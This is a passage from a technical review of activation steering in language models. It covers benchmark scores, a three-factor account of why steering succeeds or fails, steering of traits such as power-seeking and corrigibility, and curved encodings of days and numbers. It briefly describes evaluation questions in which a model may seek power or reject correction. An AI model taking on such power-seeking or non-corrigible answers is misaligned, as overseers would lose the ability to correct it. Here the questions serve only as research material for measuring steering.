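| Mean difference | 0.178 | 0.322 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.509 | 0.630 |
| One fixed vector trained to imitate prompting | 0.311 | 0.903 |
| Prompting | 0.731 | 1.075 |
| A-PSR | 0.871 | 1.120 |
| FLAS | 1.025 | 1.185 |

Jin and colleagues tested FLAS on only 100 concepts. On another 100 not used in training, it scored 1.015 in the smaller model and 1.113 in the larger one, compared with 0.762 and 1.091 for prompting.

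Autoencoder features can also do better than the original results suggested. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, labelled the features using tags from online forums. Steering with these features scored close to LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning, but still below prompting.

A method can score higher on AxBench and still have larger side effects. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) retested 23 methods and also measured knowledge, mathematics, safety and social bias. Every activation-steering method that expressed the concept more strongly than prompting also had greater side effects overall. In the smaller model, A-PSR raised the concept rating by 1.31 points and prompting by 0.96, but A-PSR lowered the relevance rating by 0.48 and prompting by only 0.11. The mean difference raised the concept rating by 0.31 but lowered relevance by 0.27 and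 fluency by 0.26. The linear probe improved the overall score by less than 0.1.

### From a push to a change in probability

AxBench shows that probe directions steer badly on average, but its scores don't separate the possible causes. Shafran and Geva start from the probability the model gives to words associated with the concept. Let h be the activation at one layer and text position, z the list of scores the model gives to every token in its vocabulary, and p the resulting probabilities. The vector r has a 1 for each token on the concept's word list and a 0 for the rest, so r·p is the total probability of the concept's words. We want to know how r·p changes when we add a small vector v to h.

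The Jacobian J is a table of slopes with one row for each token and one column for each coordinate of h. Each entry gives the rate at which that token's score changes as that coordinate increases. For a small push, the scores therefore change by

Δz ≈ Jv

The slopes depend on h, so J is different in every context.

The model turns scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which makes each probability proportional to the exponential of the score. A small change in the scores changes the probability of token i by

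Δpᵢ ≈ pᵢ(Δzᵢ − m), where m = Σ pⱼΔzⱼ

Here m is the average score change, weighted by probability. A token becomes more likely only if its score rises by more than this average, and its gain is proportional to the probability it already has. Adding up the changes for the concept's tokens gives

r·Δp ≈ Σ pᵢrᵢ(Δzᵢ − m) = Cov(r, Jv)

This is the covariance, under the model's current probabilities, between being on the word list and having a rising score. A covariance is always the product of two standard deviations and a correlation, so

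r·Δp ≈ σ(Jv) × σ(r) × Corr(r, Jv)

Shafran and Geva call σ(Jv) the capacity of the push. It measures how unevenly the push changes the scores, because raising every score by the same amount leaves all probabilities unchanged.

The responsiveness of a concept, σ(r), equals √(q(1 − q)), where q is the total probability of the concept's words. It is 0.5 when q is 0.5 and about 0.01 when q is 0.0001. It also falls as q approaches 1, because the concept's words then have little probability left to gain. Responsiveness does not depend on the steering direction.

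The alignment is the correlation. It is positive if the push favours the concept's words over the other likely words in this context, and negative if it favours the other words.

Suppose the next word can only be "green", "blue" or "red", with probabilities 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, and the concept is green. The table compares two pushes.

| Change in scores (green, blue, red) | Capacity | Responsiveness | Alignment | Predicted change in probability of "green" |
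|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | 0.30 | 0.30 | 1.00 | +0.09 |
| (1, 2, 0) | 0.90 | 0.30 | −0.11 | −0.03 |

Both pushes raise the score of "green" by 1, but the (1, 2, 0) push makes "green" less likely because it raises the score of "blue" by more.

To measure the factors in real models, Shafran and Geva collected 304 neutral sentence openings, such as "The main takeaway is". GPT-4.1-mini completed each opening once for every concept and once neutrally. They used these texts to compute mean differences and logistic probes at five depths in Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. They then scaled every direction to length 1.

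### Few directions change the output much

Capacity also predicts the size of the side effect. For a step of strength α, the Kullback–Leibler divergence K, which Sadeghi and Becker used to measure side effects, is approximately

K ≈ (α²/2) × capacity²

Shafran and Geva checked this with 64 random directions and strengths from 0.3 to 128, and the predictions closely followed the measured values.

They then asked how many directions have a high capacity. For one context, the squared capacity of v equals vᵀGv, where G is a matrix built from the Jacobian and the output probabilities. Its eigenvalues λᵢ measure the squared sensitivity along a set of perpendicular directions, and the effective number of sensitive directions is

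(Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²

If k eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, this number is k. The median was 23 in Qwen, 25 in Gemma, 30 in Mistral and 47 in Llama, or 0.7% to 1.2% of the dimensions. It rose from 8 to 13 in early layers, where it was lowest, to 37 to 97 in late ones.

Shafran and Geva conclude that only this small subspace affects the output, but that doesn't follow from a low effective number of directions. If 10 eigenvalues are 100 and another 4,000 are 0.1, the effective number is about 20, but the 4,000 weak directions still account for 29% of the total. A long step along many weak directions can therefore affect the output.

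At equal length, mean differences had 26% more capacity than probes and 90% more than random directions. This fits Sadeghi and Becker's finding that probes allow longer steps for the same side effect. But even the mean difference has far less capacity than is possible. If all the sensitivity were spread evenly over 1% of the dimensions, a direction inside that subspace would have ten times the capacity of a random one. The mean difference has only 1.9 times as much, so by this rough measure most of the mean difference lies outside the sensitive subspace.

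A longer step can make up for low capacity but not for poor alignment, because if the step favours the wrong words, doubling its length makes it favour them more.

### Which words can gain probability

According to the formula, small pushes mainly shift probability among words that are already plausible. Shafran and Geva tested whether this also holds for larger pushes by steering with mean differences and random directions at 11 strengths and recording which tokens gained probability. At strengths that kept fluency at 80% of the maximum, about 94.5% of the gains went to tokens that had been among the most likely 2.5% before steering. In Llama and Mistral, much stronger steering promoted other tokens but made the text far less fluent.

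Random directions gave the same pattern, so the limit comes mainly from the context. The limit still allows about 3,200 tokens (2.5% of Llama's vocabulary of about 128,000), enough to include words for many concepts.

The test with long steps matters because the first-order formula is least reliable for unlikely words. If a word has a probability of 0.0001 and a push raises only that word's score by 10, the formula predicts a gain of 0.001, but the exact gain is 0.69. A strong push can therefore promote a rare word despite its low responsiveness. In the experiment, however, such pushes along the tested directions usually damaged the text before they promoted the word.

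### How the best direction changes with the context

To study alignment, Shafran and Geva computed the direction that best promotes a concept's words in a given context:

v* ∝ (G + λI)⁻¹JᵀFr

F is the matrix that turns small score changes into probability changes, and λ is a very small constant that keeps the calculation stable. Without λ, this direction has the highest possible correlation with the word list.

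For each concept, they computed v* at several positions in eight neutral texts. In early layers, the directions for the same concept in different contexts were nearly perpendicular. They became more similar in later layers, but the average cosine similarity stayed below 0.2 in most of the models.

Two different directions could have the same effect, so they also took the best direction from one context and used it in another. In early layers, it had on average less than a tenth of the alignment of the second context's own best direction, and in later layers it had at most 0.4 of that alignment.

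Some of this variation may come from how v* is defined. Multiplying by the inverse of G gives extra weight to directions the model is insensitive to, much as a probe gives extra weight to directions along which activations vary little, so small differences between contexts can rotate v* a long way. The plain gradient JᵀFr gives the largest effect for a step of fixed length and might be more consistent, just as mean differences are more stable than probe weights.

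The best place to steer also varies. Shafran and Geva took the text "Box A is blue. Box B is green. Box A's color is", added the mean difference for green at each position in turn, and calculated the effect on the probability that the next word is "green". The output position is the same each time, so responsiveness doesn't change.

Capacity is highest at the final position, where the model is about to answer, but alignment there is only 0.14. At the word "green", seven positions earlier, alignment is 0.88, about 6.3 times as high. The calculated effect at "green" is 3.2 times as large, so capacity there must be about half of what it is at the final position. (The paper describes the final position's capacity as more than three times that of earlier positions, which can't be true of "green" if the other figures are right.) Choosing a position by capacity alone would therefore select the final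 one, even though the calculated effect is larger at "green".

### High and low values of the three factors

A larger experiment tested whether the factors also predict the effects of actual steps. Shafran and Geva took 16,000 256-token passages of web text and steered at one of the last eight positions, using the mean difference for each concept. They labelled the top quarter of cases for each factor "high" and the bottom quarter "low", then compared all eight combinations of high and low.

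Steering increased the likelihood of the concept's words most when capacity, responsiveness and alignment were all high. Low capacity reduced this gain by 84%, and low responsiveness by 95%. With low alignment, the concept's words could become less likely. When all three factors were low, steering had almost no effect. Across the four models, 26% to 31% of the labelled cases had exactly one low factor, so a single low factor is a common reason for steering to fail.

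The percentages don't rank the factors by importance, because they depend on how far apart the top and bottom quarters lie, and responsiveness can vary by orders of magnitude between contexts. The formula predicts the reversal if the bottom quarter for alignment includes negative correlations. The experiment shows that such cases occur in ordinary text, even with a direction computed to promote the concept.

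### Probes restricted to sensitive directions

These results suggest a simple way to improve a probe for steering. For each concept and layer, Shafran and Geva averaged the matrices G over the training texts and over the current and next seven output positions. They kept the 128 directions with the greatest average sensitivity (3% to 4% of the dimensions). To train what they call a causal probe, they fit a logistic probe and projected its weight vector onto the span of these directions after every training step.

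They then generated continuations of 16 neutral openings while adding one direction at every step. A language model rated how clearly each text expressed the concept and how fluent it was. The score was the harmonic mean of these two ratings, as in AxBench. They chose the steering strength using a separate set of openings. The median improvement over an ordinary probe was 118% in Gemma, 57% in Qwen, 23% in Mistral and 17% in Llama. Median detection accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%.

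Most of the improvement came from stronger expression of the concept, with little change in fluency. The restricted probes often did about as well as the mean difference, so they offer little advantage for steering alone. They are more useful when one vector must both detect and steer.

The restriction may help partly because it regularises the probe, leaving it far fewer ways to fit accidental features of 486 training texts. Stronger regularisation also improved steering in Sadeghi and Becker's experiments. The comparison doesn't include a probe restricted to the 128 directions in which the activations vary most, which would be a useful control.

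A causal probe is still a global direction. Averaging G over many texts helped, so the sensitive directions must have something in common across those texts. The restriction ensures only that a push along the probe changes the output, and the choice of words still depends on the probe's training labels.

### What small steps and word lists leave out

The three-factor formula describes an infinitely small push at one activation. A push of practical size can move the activation to a point where the Jacobian is different. In the three-word example, the formula predicts a gain of 0.09 for the (1, 0, 0) push, but the exact gain is 0.13. For later positions, Shafran and Geva calculate the effect with the intervening words held fixed. In real generation, steering can change those words, and each new word changes the context for the next. The steering scores for causal probes include the effect of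 these changes because they come from freely generated text.

The word lists are crude as well. A token belongs to a concept's list if it occurs in the concept's training texts and never in the neutral ones. There is only one neutral sentence for each opening, so many ordinary words are missing from the neutral texts by chance, and they enter the list if GPT-4.1-mini used them even once in the concept's texts. The lists also don't account for word order or meaning, so "I trust you" and "I would never trust you" count equally as trust. A list may miss most of what matters for a concept such as a formal tone, which many common words express together.

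These flaws affect responsiveness and alignment, which both depend on r. They don't affect capacity or the comparison of probes, because G doesn't contain the word list, and a language model judged the steered texts by meaning.

### How a fixed direction can still work on average

A fixed vector can work on average even though the best direction changes so much with the context. For a small push v, the change in the concept's probability is v·g(h), where g(h) = JᵀFr is the local gradient. Averaged over contexts, the change is v·E[g(h)]. As with the image generators, the best fixed vector of a given length therefore points along the average gradient, and it works on average as long as the local gradients don't cancel out.

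When gradients from different contexts share a small component, transfer tests between single contexts understate what an averaged direction can do. Suppose each context's gradient has length 1, with a component of 0.45 along a shared axis and 0.89 along its own axis, which is perpendicular to all the others. Any two gradients then have a cosine of only 0.2 (0.45²). Using one context's gradient in another gives 20% of the best possible effect, but a step of the same length along the shared axis gives 45% in every context. To match the effect of each context's own gradient, the step along the shared axis would have to be about 2.2 times as long, which increases its side effects.

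In real text, the shared component also varies and is sometimes negative. Even when the average is positive, the direction can therefore do nothing or suppress the concept in many contexts.

A fixed direction can make an answer express a concept even if only a few positions respond to steering, and once one of the concept's words appears, related words often become more likely. Shafran and Geva found that positions do differ in how they respond. Before each new word, they recalculated the predicted effect of steering at each position and added the mean difference only at the quarter with the best predicted effects. Compared with steering a random quarter, this raised the final score in 19 of 20 combinations of model and layer, by 44% on average. Steering the worst quarter lowered it by 16%. The vector was the same throughout, so choosing where to add it can improve steering without a new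 direction for each context.

The AxBench scores also depend heavily on which fixed vector is used. In Gemma-2-9B, the vector that Heyman and Vandeputte trained to imitate prompting scored 0.903, while the mean difference scored 0.322 and the probe 0.108. Varying the trained vector's strength from token to token barely changed its score (0.900). In Gemma-2-2B, their fixed vector scored only 0.311, and varying its strength raised this to 0.367.

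Jin and colleagues argue that effective steering has to be nonlinear and different at each position. The pushes that FLAS learned for different tokens had an average cosine of only 0.294, and limiting FLAS to a single step in the smaller model lowered its score on unseen concepts from 1.015 to 0.837. But the pushes still have a good deal in common. If they all had the same length, their average direction would have a cosine of about 0.54 (√0.294) with a typical push. Together with the fixed vector's score of 0.903 in the larger model, this suggests that adapting to the context improves steering, although a well-chosen global direction can achieve much of the effect. An intermediate option is to use several fixed directions, one for each group of similar contexts, which may suit behavioural traits whose steering directions fall into clusters.

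## Power-seeking, corrigibility and other behavioural traits

AxBench tests whether a text contains a concept. Researchers also steer behavioural traits, such as power-seeking (wanting more influence or control) and corrigibility (accepting correction, modification or shutdown by humans). They usually add a mean difference. This strengthens most traits on average, but for some of them it moves almost half of the inputs the wrong way. A newer method, Curveball steering, steers along a curve instead of a straight line. It beat the mean difference in most multiple-choice tests but did worse in several tests of free writing.

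### Two answers to the same question

Most of the evidence comes from multiple-choice questions that Perez and colleagues generated with a language model in 2022. Each question has one answer that shows the trait and one that doesn't. In a question about power-seeking, a healthcare team offers the model an influential role in life-and-death decisions, and the model can either welcome the power or ask for a lesser, advisory role. In a question about "myopic reward", the preference for small immediate rewards, the model chooses between 10 dollars now and 100 dollars in a week.

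To build a steering vector, researchers run the model twice on each question, once with the letter of the matching answer already filled in and once with the other letter. They record the activation at the letter both times. If aᵢ⁺ and aᵢ⁻ are the two activations for question i, the steering vector is

v = average of (aᵢ⁺ − aᵢ⁻)

The average of the differences equals the difference of the averages, so v is an ordinary mean difference. Because both activations in a pair follow the same question, differences between questions can't confound v. Pairing also provides a difference vector for each question, which can be compared with v. The two activations still differ in the answer letter, so researchers shuffle the options to make "A" the matching answer about as often as "B".

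### Inputs that move the wrong way

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, tested this method on 40 datasets in Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat. They preferred the mean difference to a logistic regression direction because its length already suits the scale of the activations, whereas a direction of length 1 needs extra tuning. They measured the margin on each test question (the model's score for the matching letter minus its score for the other) at seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5. They then fitted a straight line to the margins and called its slope the steerability.

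The slope varied widely between questions about the same trait. For several traits, almost half of the questions had a negative slope, which means that adding the vector made the matching answer less likely. Tan and colleagues call such inputs anti-steerable.

The answer format was part of the cause. Despite the shuffling, the vectors often worked better when the matching answer had one particular letter, or was "Yes" instead of "No". Suppose a vector raises the matching answer's margin by 0.5 but also raises "A" by 1 relative to "B". The margin then rises by 1.5 when "A" is the matching answer and falls by 0.5 when "B" is. The average gain is 0.5, but the margin falls on half of the questions. Letters and yes/no wording explained much of the variation for some traits and little for others.

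Datasets that were easier to steer in one model tended to be easier to steer in the other (a rank correlation of 0.77), so Tan and colleagues concluded that steerability depends mostly on the dataset. They also tested the vectors on prompts with added instructions, such as a statement that the model has or lacks the trait. The vectors usually still worked, but less well on average. A global direction has to work on prompts that differ from the training questions, because success on similar questions supports only a locally linear representation.

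Later results suggest that the dataset matters less than this correlation implies. Tan and colleagues give myopic reward as an example of a trait whose slopes form two clusters. In *Sweep Less, Steer More*, Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026) steered the same trait with mean differences in three newer models. The share of myopic answers rose from 24% to 98% in Gemma-2-9B, from 68% to 92% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 34% to 90% in Qwen3.5-9B. They chose the layer and strength separately for each trait, allowed multipliers up to 10, and counted final answers instead of changes in the margin, so the two studies are not directly comparable. Still, a trait that responds unreliably in one setting can be easy to steer in another.

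### How well the difference vectors agree

In *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) looked for a geometric explanation, using 36 of these datasets and Llama-2-7B-Chat. Steering moved about a third of all questions the wrong way, and the share ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets. Steering had a larger effect and moved fewer questions the wrong way in datasets where the average cosine between each pair's difference vector and v was high. When the difference vectors point in many directions, v aligns well with few of them.

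*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025), a longer study of the same datasets, shows how large the disagreement is. Difference vectors that point in different directions partly cancel when averaged, so v is shorter than a typical difference vector. Difference vectors were on average about twice as long as v for the most steerable traits and more than four times as long for the least steerable. If all difference vectors for a trait had the same length, their average cosine with v would be the inverse of this ratio, or about 0.5 for the most steerable traits and less than 0.25 for the least. With 500 pairs, unrelated vectors would have an average cosine of about 0.04. Even for the most steerable traits, a typical difference vector therefore points about 60° away from v.

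Braun concludes that less steerable traits may need a more flexible method than adding one vector. But the answer letters alone could produce much of the disagreement between difference vectors. Suppose the trait shifts the activation by a vector b of length 1, and changing the answer from "B" to "A" shifts it by a perpendicular vector l of length 3. The difference vector is b + l when "A" is the matching answer and b − l when "B" is. These two vectors average to b, the trait's direction, but each has a cosine of only 0.32 with it. In this example the trait is perfectly linear, and the answer letters cause all of the disagreement.

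Step length also explains part of the link between agreement and effect size. Both studies add v at its natural length, and cancellation makes v shorter when agreement is poor, so traits with poor agreement get shorter steps. The share of questions that move the wrong way is better evidence, because shortening a small step doesn't reverse its effect.

Increasing the agreement between difference vectors did not improve steering. Braun and colleagues built the pairs in seven ways, varying whether the prompts included filled-in letters, instructions to show or avoid the trait, and worked examples. The cosines between the resulting vectors ranged from 0.07 to 0.86, but no version clearly steered better, and each moved 29% to 43% of the questions the wrong way. When the prompts contained instructions and no filled-in letter, 10 pairs were enough to get nearly the same vector as the full set. The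 difference vectors must therefore have agreed closely, probably because every pair contained the same two instructions. Agreement helps predict which traits steer well when the prompt format is the same, but it doesn't help choose between formats.

### Separation along the mean-difference line

The second predictor is how well v separates the two classes of activations. Braun and colleagues projected every training activation onto v and calculated the discriminability index

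d′ = (m₊ − m₋) / √((s₊² + s₋²)/2)

where m₊ and m₋ are the average positions of the two classes along v, and s₊ and s₋ are their standard deviations. If the positions are normally distributed with equal spread, a d′ of 1 corresponds to an AUROC of 0.76 and a d′ of 3 to an AUROC of 0.98. For the most steerable traits, the classes didn't overlap at all. For the least steerable, they overlapped heavily. A higher d′ went with larger effects and fewer questions that moved the wrong way.

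Braun repeated the analysis with the weight vectors of a logistic regression and a Fisher discriminant. Along these directions, even the least steerable traits showed little or no overlap. This is expected, because Braun fitted each classifier to 1,000 activations and measured separation on the same activations. A linear classifier can almost always separate that few points in 4,096 dimensions. The d′ values for the Fisher discriminant also did not correlate significantly with those for the mean difference. Separation along the steering vector itself is therefore the more useful measure.

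The relation holds beyond Llama 2. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (Bhattarai and Alhanai, 2026) compared 38 datasets across many layers of six models. The ratio of v's squared length to the total variance within the two classes correlated with steerability at 0.69 to 0.82, and the average agreement of the difference vectors correlated at 0.63 to 0.82. An estimate of how many dimensions the difference vectors occupy correlated only weakly, at 0.16 to 0.39. Steerability here is again the slope per multiple of v, so a longer v raises both the ratio and the slope.

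In artificial data with a known trait direction, the ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with how closely v matched that direction. This supports the idea that steering fails in real models when the examples give a poor estimate of the right direction. But the artificial traits were linear by design, so the test can't distinguish a badly estimated direction from a trait that has no single direction.

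A direction can also separate the classes without affecting the output. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, a 2026 paper, measures how well a concept lines up with the model's output weights. The correlation between this measure and steering success was 0.72 to 0.87.

To choose a layer, Hundia and colleagues tested only the three with the highest d′ out of 22. The best of these gave a median of 97% of the improvement available from a full search. In free writing the figure was 90% to 100%, depending on which tokens they used to compute v. They also tried to predict whether steering would work on an individual input from the position of its activation along v. This worked in multiple-choice tests for traits with a high d′, but not consistently in free writing.

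### Curved and straight distances

Raval, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Curveball Steering*, give a different explanation for unreliable steering. They argue that activations lie on curved surfaces, so a straight step pushes them off the data manifold. To test for curvature, they trained several variational autoencoders, like the one in the molecule generator, to compress the activations for one trait into short codes z. For 500 random pairs of activations, they calculated

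R = (length of the shortest path between the codes) / ‖z₁ − z₂‖

Raval and colleagues measured the length of the path between two codes by how far the decoded activation moves along it, and measured the straight-line distance between the codes directly. For many pairs, the ratio of the two, R, was far from 1, and its typical values differed between power-seeking, wealth-seeking, self-awareness and corrigibility. They take this as evidence against a linear representation.

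That conclusion doesn't follow, because the two distances use different units. If the decoder multiplies every code by 5, R is 5 for every pair even though the space is flat. The variation in R is therefore more informative than its level, but R can vary in a flat space too. A decoder that turns (z₁, z₂) into (5z₁, z₂) gives an R of 5 for pairs that differ only in the first coordinate and 1 for pairs that differ only in the second. Unequal stretching like this is likely, because training pushes all the code's coordinates towards the same spread, while activations vary much more in some directions than in others.

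A better test would divide the length of the path by the straight distance between the two decoded activations. This ratio is 1 for any linear decoder and larger only where the surface bends. For example, it is 1.57 for the two ends of a half circle.

### How Curveball steering works

Curveball steering relies on kernel principal component analysis (kernel PCA). Ordinary PCA describes data by its position along the few straight directions in which it varies most. Kernel PCA does the same after adding new coordinates, such as squares and products of the original ones. A straight line in the enlarged space can correspond to a curve among the original activations. The method has five steps:

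1. Compare every pair of training activations a and b with the formula (a·b + γ)ᵖ, where γ is a constant and p is usually 2 or 3. This gives the same result as adding the squares and products explicitly, but takes much less computation.
2. Use these comparisons to describe each activation with 20 new coordinates.
3. Average the new coordinates of each class, subtract one average from the other, and scale the result to length 1.
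4. For each token the model generates, convert its activation to the 20 coordinates, add a multiple of this direction, and convert the result back to an ordinary activation. The conversion back is approximate.
5. Add back the residual, the part of the original activation that the 20 coordinates could not reproduce.

Curveball steers in the same direction for every input in the new coordinates, but the resulting change in the activation depends on the starting point. With p = 1, the method reduces to steering with ordinary PCA. It takes more computation than adding a vector because it has to compare each new activation with all the training activations.

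### A test with adjustable curvature

Raval and colleagues first tried Curveball on artificial data. They placed two classes of points on a sphere of radius 10/κ, where κ sets the curvature, and mapped the points into 512 dimensions. They then steered points from one class towards the average of the other at strengths from 0 to 20. Below a κ of about 2, Curveball and straight steering performed similarly. Above about 8, straight steering pushed the points far from the data, while Curveball remained stable. Across all combinations of curvature and strength, Curveball got at least as close to the target as straight steering in 72.9% of cases.

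Two features of this test favour Curveball. First, raising κ shrinks the data as well as bending them. Before the mapping, two points can be at most 20/κ apart, which is 10 at κ = 2 and 1 at κ = 20. The range of steering strengths stays the same, so a straight step can overshoot the smaller dataset even if the data are flat. Second, for these artificial data, Curveball converts back to ordinary coordinates by taking a weighted average of training points, which can't lie far outside the data at any strength. Testing the straight method on flat data shrunk by the same factor would show how much of its failure comes from curvature.

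### Results in two small language models

The language-model tests used Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and Phi-3.5-mini-Instruct, at one layer each. Raval and colleagues generated thousands of new examples for each of eight traits. For the first four traits in the table, the figures are percentage-point increases in the probability of the matching option. For the other four, they are increases in a language model's rating of free responses, on a scale from 0 to 100. "Straight" means a mean difference scaled to length 1.

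| Trait | Llama, straight | Llama, Curveball | Phi, straight | Phi, Curveball |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking | 16 | 47 | 2.9 | 14.9 |
| Wealth-seeking | 15 | 28 | 2.3 | 6.7 |
| Self-awareness | 14 | 24 | 0.6 | 25.4 |
| Corrigibility | 21 | 17 | 2.1 | 93.4 |
| Rudeness | 85.7 | 26.1 | 61 | 100 |
| Humour | 54.9 | 28.2 | 85 | 75 |
| Sadness | 15.4 | 19.5 | 85 | 100 |
| Excitement | 41.4 | 37.9 | 90 | 90 |

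Curveball did better than the straight vector in seven of the eight multiple-choice comparisons. In free writing, it did better in three, worse in four and the same in one. Its average gain across the four writing traits was 28 points on Llama, compared with 49 for the straight vector, and 91 points on Phi, compared with 80.

The largest difference, for corrigibility on Phi, may be due more to a weak baseline than to Curveball. Hundia and colleagues also steered corrigibility with a mean difference, and the share of corrigible answers rose from 44% to 84% in Gemma-2-9B and from 32% to 84% in Qwen3.5-9B. They used other models and questions, but the straight vector's gain of 2 points on Phi is very low by comparison. All four of its multiple-choice gains on Phi are below 3 points, so the layer or the range of strengths may not have suited it in that test. The same kind of vector had large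 effects on Phi's free writing.

Curveball's strength is in units of the new coordinates, so equal strengths don't mean equally long steps. Raval and colleagues report each method's best result over a range of strengths but, unlike Sadeghi and Becker, don't match side effects. They also don't test probe weights, which would probably not have made a stronger baseline because they have mostly steered worse than mean differences in other language-model comparisons. Neither model has more than 4 billion parameters, and it is unclear whether the results would hold in larger ones.

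### Clusters within one trait

Raval and colleagues also examined why a single direction might fall short. They divided Llama's activations for non-corrigible answers into clusters and computed the mean difference from each cluster to the matching corrigible answers. These vectors pointed well away from the overall mean difference and formed distinct groups. Small Curveball steps from different starting points also fell into groups with different directions. Shafran and Geva likewise found that the best direction varies with context, but the variation in Raval and colleagues' results has a simple structure.

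Clustering alone doesn't explain Curveball's successes, because the straight vector did better in one multiple-choice case, corrigibility on Llama. The clusters may also reflect the answer letters. In the earlier example, the difference vectors are b + l and b − l, which form two groups with a cosine of −0.8 even though the trait has a single direction. Raval and colleagues report clearer clusters for the multiple-choice traits than for the writing traits, which have no answer letters. Checking which answer letter goes with each activation would test this explanation.

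The answer letters could also help explain why Curveball did better in multiple-choice tests. Whether "A" shows the trait depends on the order of the options, so the letter to promote depends on a product of two variables, like disc colour in Othello. A kernel with p = 2 includes such products, which a fixed vector can't represent.

Raval and colleagues suggest a way to choose between the methods. For each trait, they correlated the length of Curveball's step with the distance from the activation to its matching answer. The rank correlation was 0.38 to 0.54 for power-seeking, wealth-seeking and self-awareness, the three traits for which Curveball clearly did better on Llama. It was −0.42 for corrigibility and close to zero for most of the writing traits. With only eight traits, the pattern could reflect the difference between multiple-choice questions and free writing. They didn't test using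 a separate fixed vector for each cluster, and such vectors could adapt to clustered directions without a curved method.

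## Days, months, ages and estimated numbers: encodings along a curve

It is easier to test for a curved encoding with days of the week than with a trait such as corrigibility, for which nobody knows what shape to expect. Days have a fixed order that returns to its start, so a circle is a natural shape for them, and no single direction follows a circle all the way round. Experiments on days, ages and numbers show that steering in a straight line can reach a chosen value and still produce the wrong outputs on the way there.

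### Circles and helices

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) used sparse autoencoders to find features in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, then grouped the features that point in similar directions. In some groups, the days of the week or months of the year appeared in calendar order around a circle.

One test of whether models use these circles relied on prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 questions about days and 125 of 144 about months correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 has the circles too but answered only 8 and 10 correctly, so a clear circle doesn't prove that a model can calculate with it.

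A linear probe can read a position on a circle if it has two outputs. Engels and colleagues trained one to predict cos(2πd/7) and sin(2πd/7), where d is the number of the day. To change the day, they moved the activation to the point where the probe outputs the new day's cosine and sine, and set the rest of the activation to its average over all prompts. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as copying in the whole activation from a prompt about the new day. Probe weights can therefore steer a circular variable if there are two weight vectors and the step depends on the starting value.

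Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that three mid-sized language models represent numbers on a more complicated curve, a generalised helix, which combines steady movement along an axis with movement around circles. In decimal notation, the last digit similarly repeats every 10 numbers. The models add two numbers using the Clock algorithm, which adds angles like successive turns of a clock hand.

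The circles make neighbouring numbers much easier to tell apart when there is noise. If the numbers from 0 to 99 lie evenly along a line of length 2, neighbours are 0.02 apart, but on a circle of radius 1 that repeats every 10 numbers, they are 0.62 apart. The line can distinguish 23 from 33, which share a point on the circle, even with some noise. Kantamneni and Tegmark likewise suggest that the Clock algorithm improves accuracy. Their preliminary results indicate that the model GPT-J would add much less accurately with its linear encoding alone.

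Steering along the axis of such a helix changes the encoded size of a number but not its last digit. A step that raises the size from 23 to 26 leaves the circle for the last digit at 3, so later layers receive two incompatible values.

### Why no single direction follows the circle

Put the seven days on a circle of radius 1, with Monday at 0° and each following day 51.4° further on. Thursday is then at about 154°. Any affine function of the two coordinates takes the form

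f(φ) = b + A cos(φ − φ₀)

on the circle, where φ is the angle and b, A and φ₀ are constants. It rises along one half of the circle and falls along the other. The number of the day instead rises all the way from Monday to Sunday and then drops back at once. The best linear probe for the day's number has an R² of 0.66 and makes these predictions:

| | Mon | Tue | Wed | Thu | Fri | Sat | Sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
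| Number of the day | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Probe's prediction | 2.0 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 3.0 | 4.8 | 5.2 | 4.0 |

The probe places Monday after Wednesday. Its weight vector points to 244°, close to Saturday at 257°, so a long step along it pushes the representation of every day roughly in Saturday's direction.

A mean difference for "one day later" fails in another way. The seven steps from each day to the next lead back to the starting point, so their average is exactly zero.

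A vector computed from one pair of days works only for that pair, so it can't move every day forward by the same number of days. Thursday minus Monday is (−1.90, 0.43), and adding it to Monday gives Thursday exactly. Adding it to Friday should give Monday, three days later, but gives (−2.80, 0), which is almost three times as far from the centre as any day and on the side opposite Monday.

### Long chords and short arcs

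The straight line from Monday to Thursday also passes through an unusual region, far from every day. Its midpoint, at a radius of cos 77.1° ≈ 0.22, is 0.81 from the nearest days, Tuesday and Wednesday, and 1.22 from Saturday, on the opposite side.

On a short arc, the straight line hardly differs from the circle. For an arc that extends 10° on either side of its centre, the midpoint of the chord lies at a radius of cos 10° ≈ 0.985, only 1.5% inside the circle. In general, if the arc extends by an angle a on either side, measured in radians, the gap is

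1 − cos a ≈ a²/2

so halving the arc reduces the gap to about a quarter. Between neighbouring days the gap is 10%. One direction can thus work well for small changes near one starting point and fail for large changes or other starting points, even on a perfectly regular curve.

*PersonaManifold* (2026), which studies how language models represent personas, proposes predicting when curved steering will help by dividing the distance along the curve by the straight-line distance. Where this ratio is low, the paper's straight and curved paths nearly coincide. On the circle, the ratio is 1.005 for the 20° arc, 1.03 for neighbouring days and 1.38 for Monday and Thursday. But calculating the ratio requires a reliable estimate of the curve.

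### Straight and curved paths in Llama

In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of path in Llama 3.1 8B. They used simple addition questions whose answers were days, months, letters or ages from 10 to 100. For each possible answer, they averaged the activations at layer 28 of 32, just before the model replies. They then fitted a smooth curve through these averages, which closes into a loop for days and months.

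They built a second curve from the model's output probabilities. A model asked for the day four days after Monday gives most of the probability to Friday and much of the rest to nearby days, so its output probabilities also reflect the order of the days. Before fitting this curve, they took the square root of each probability, which makes straight-line distance a sensible measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ.

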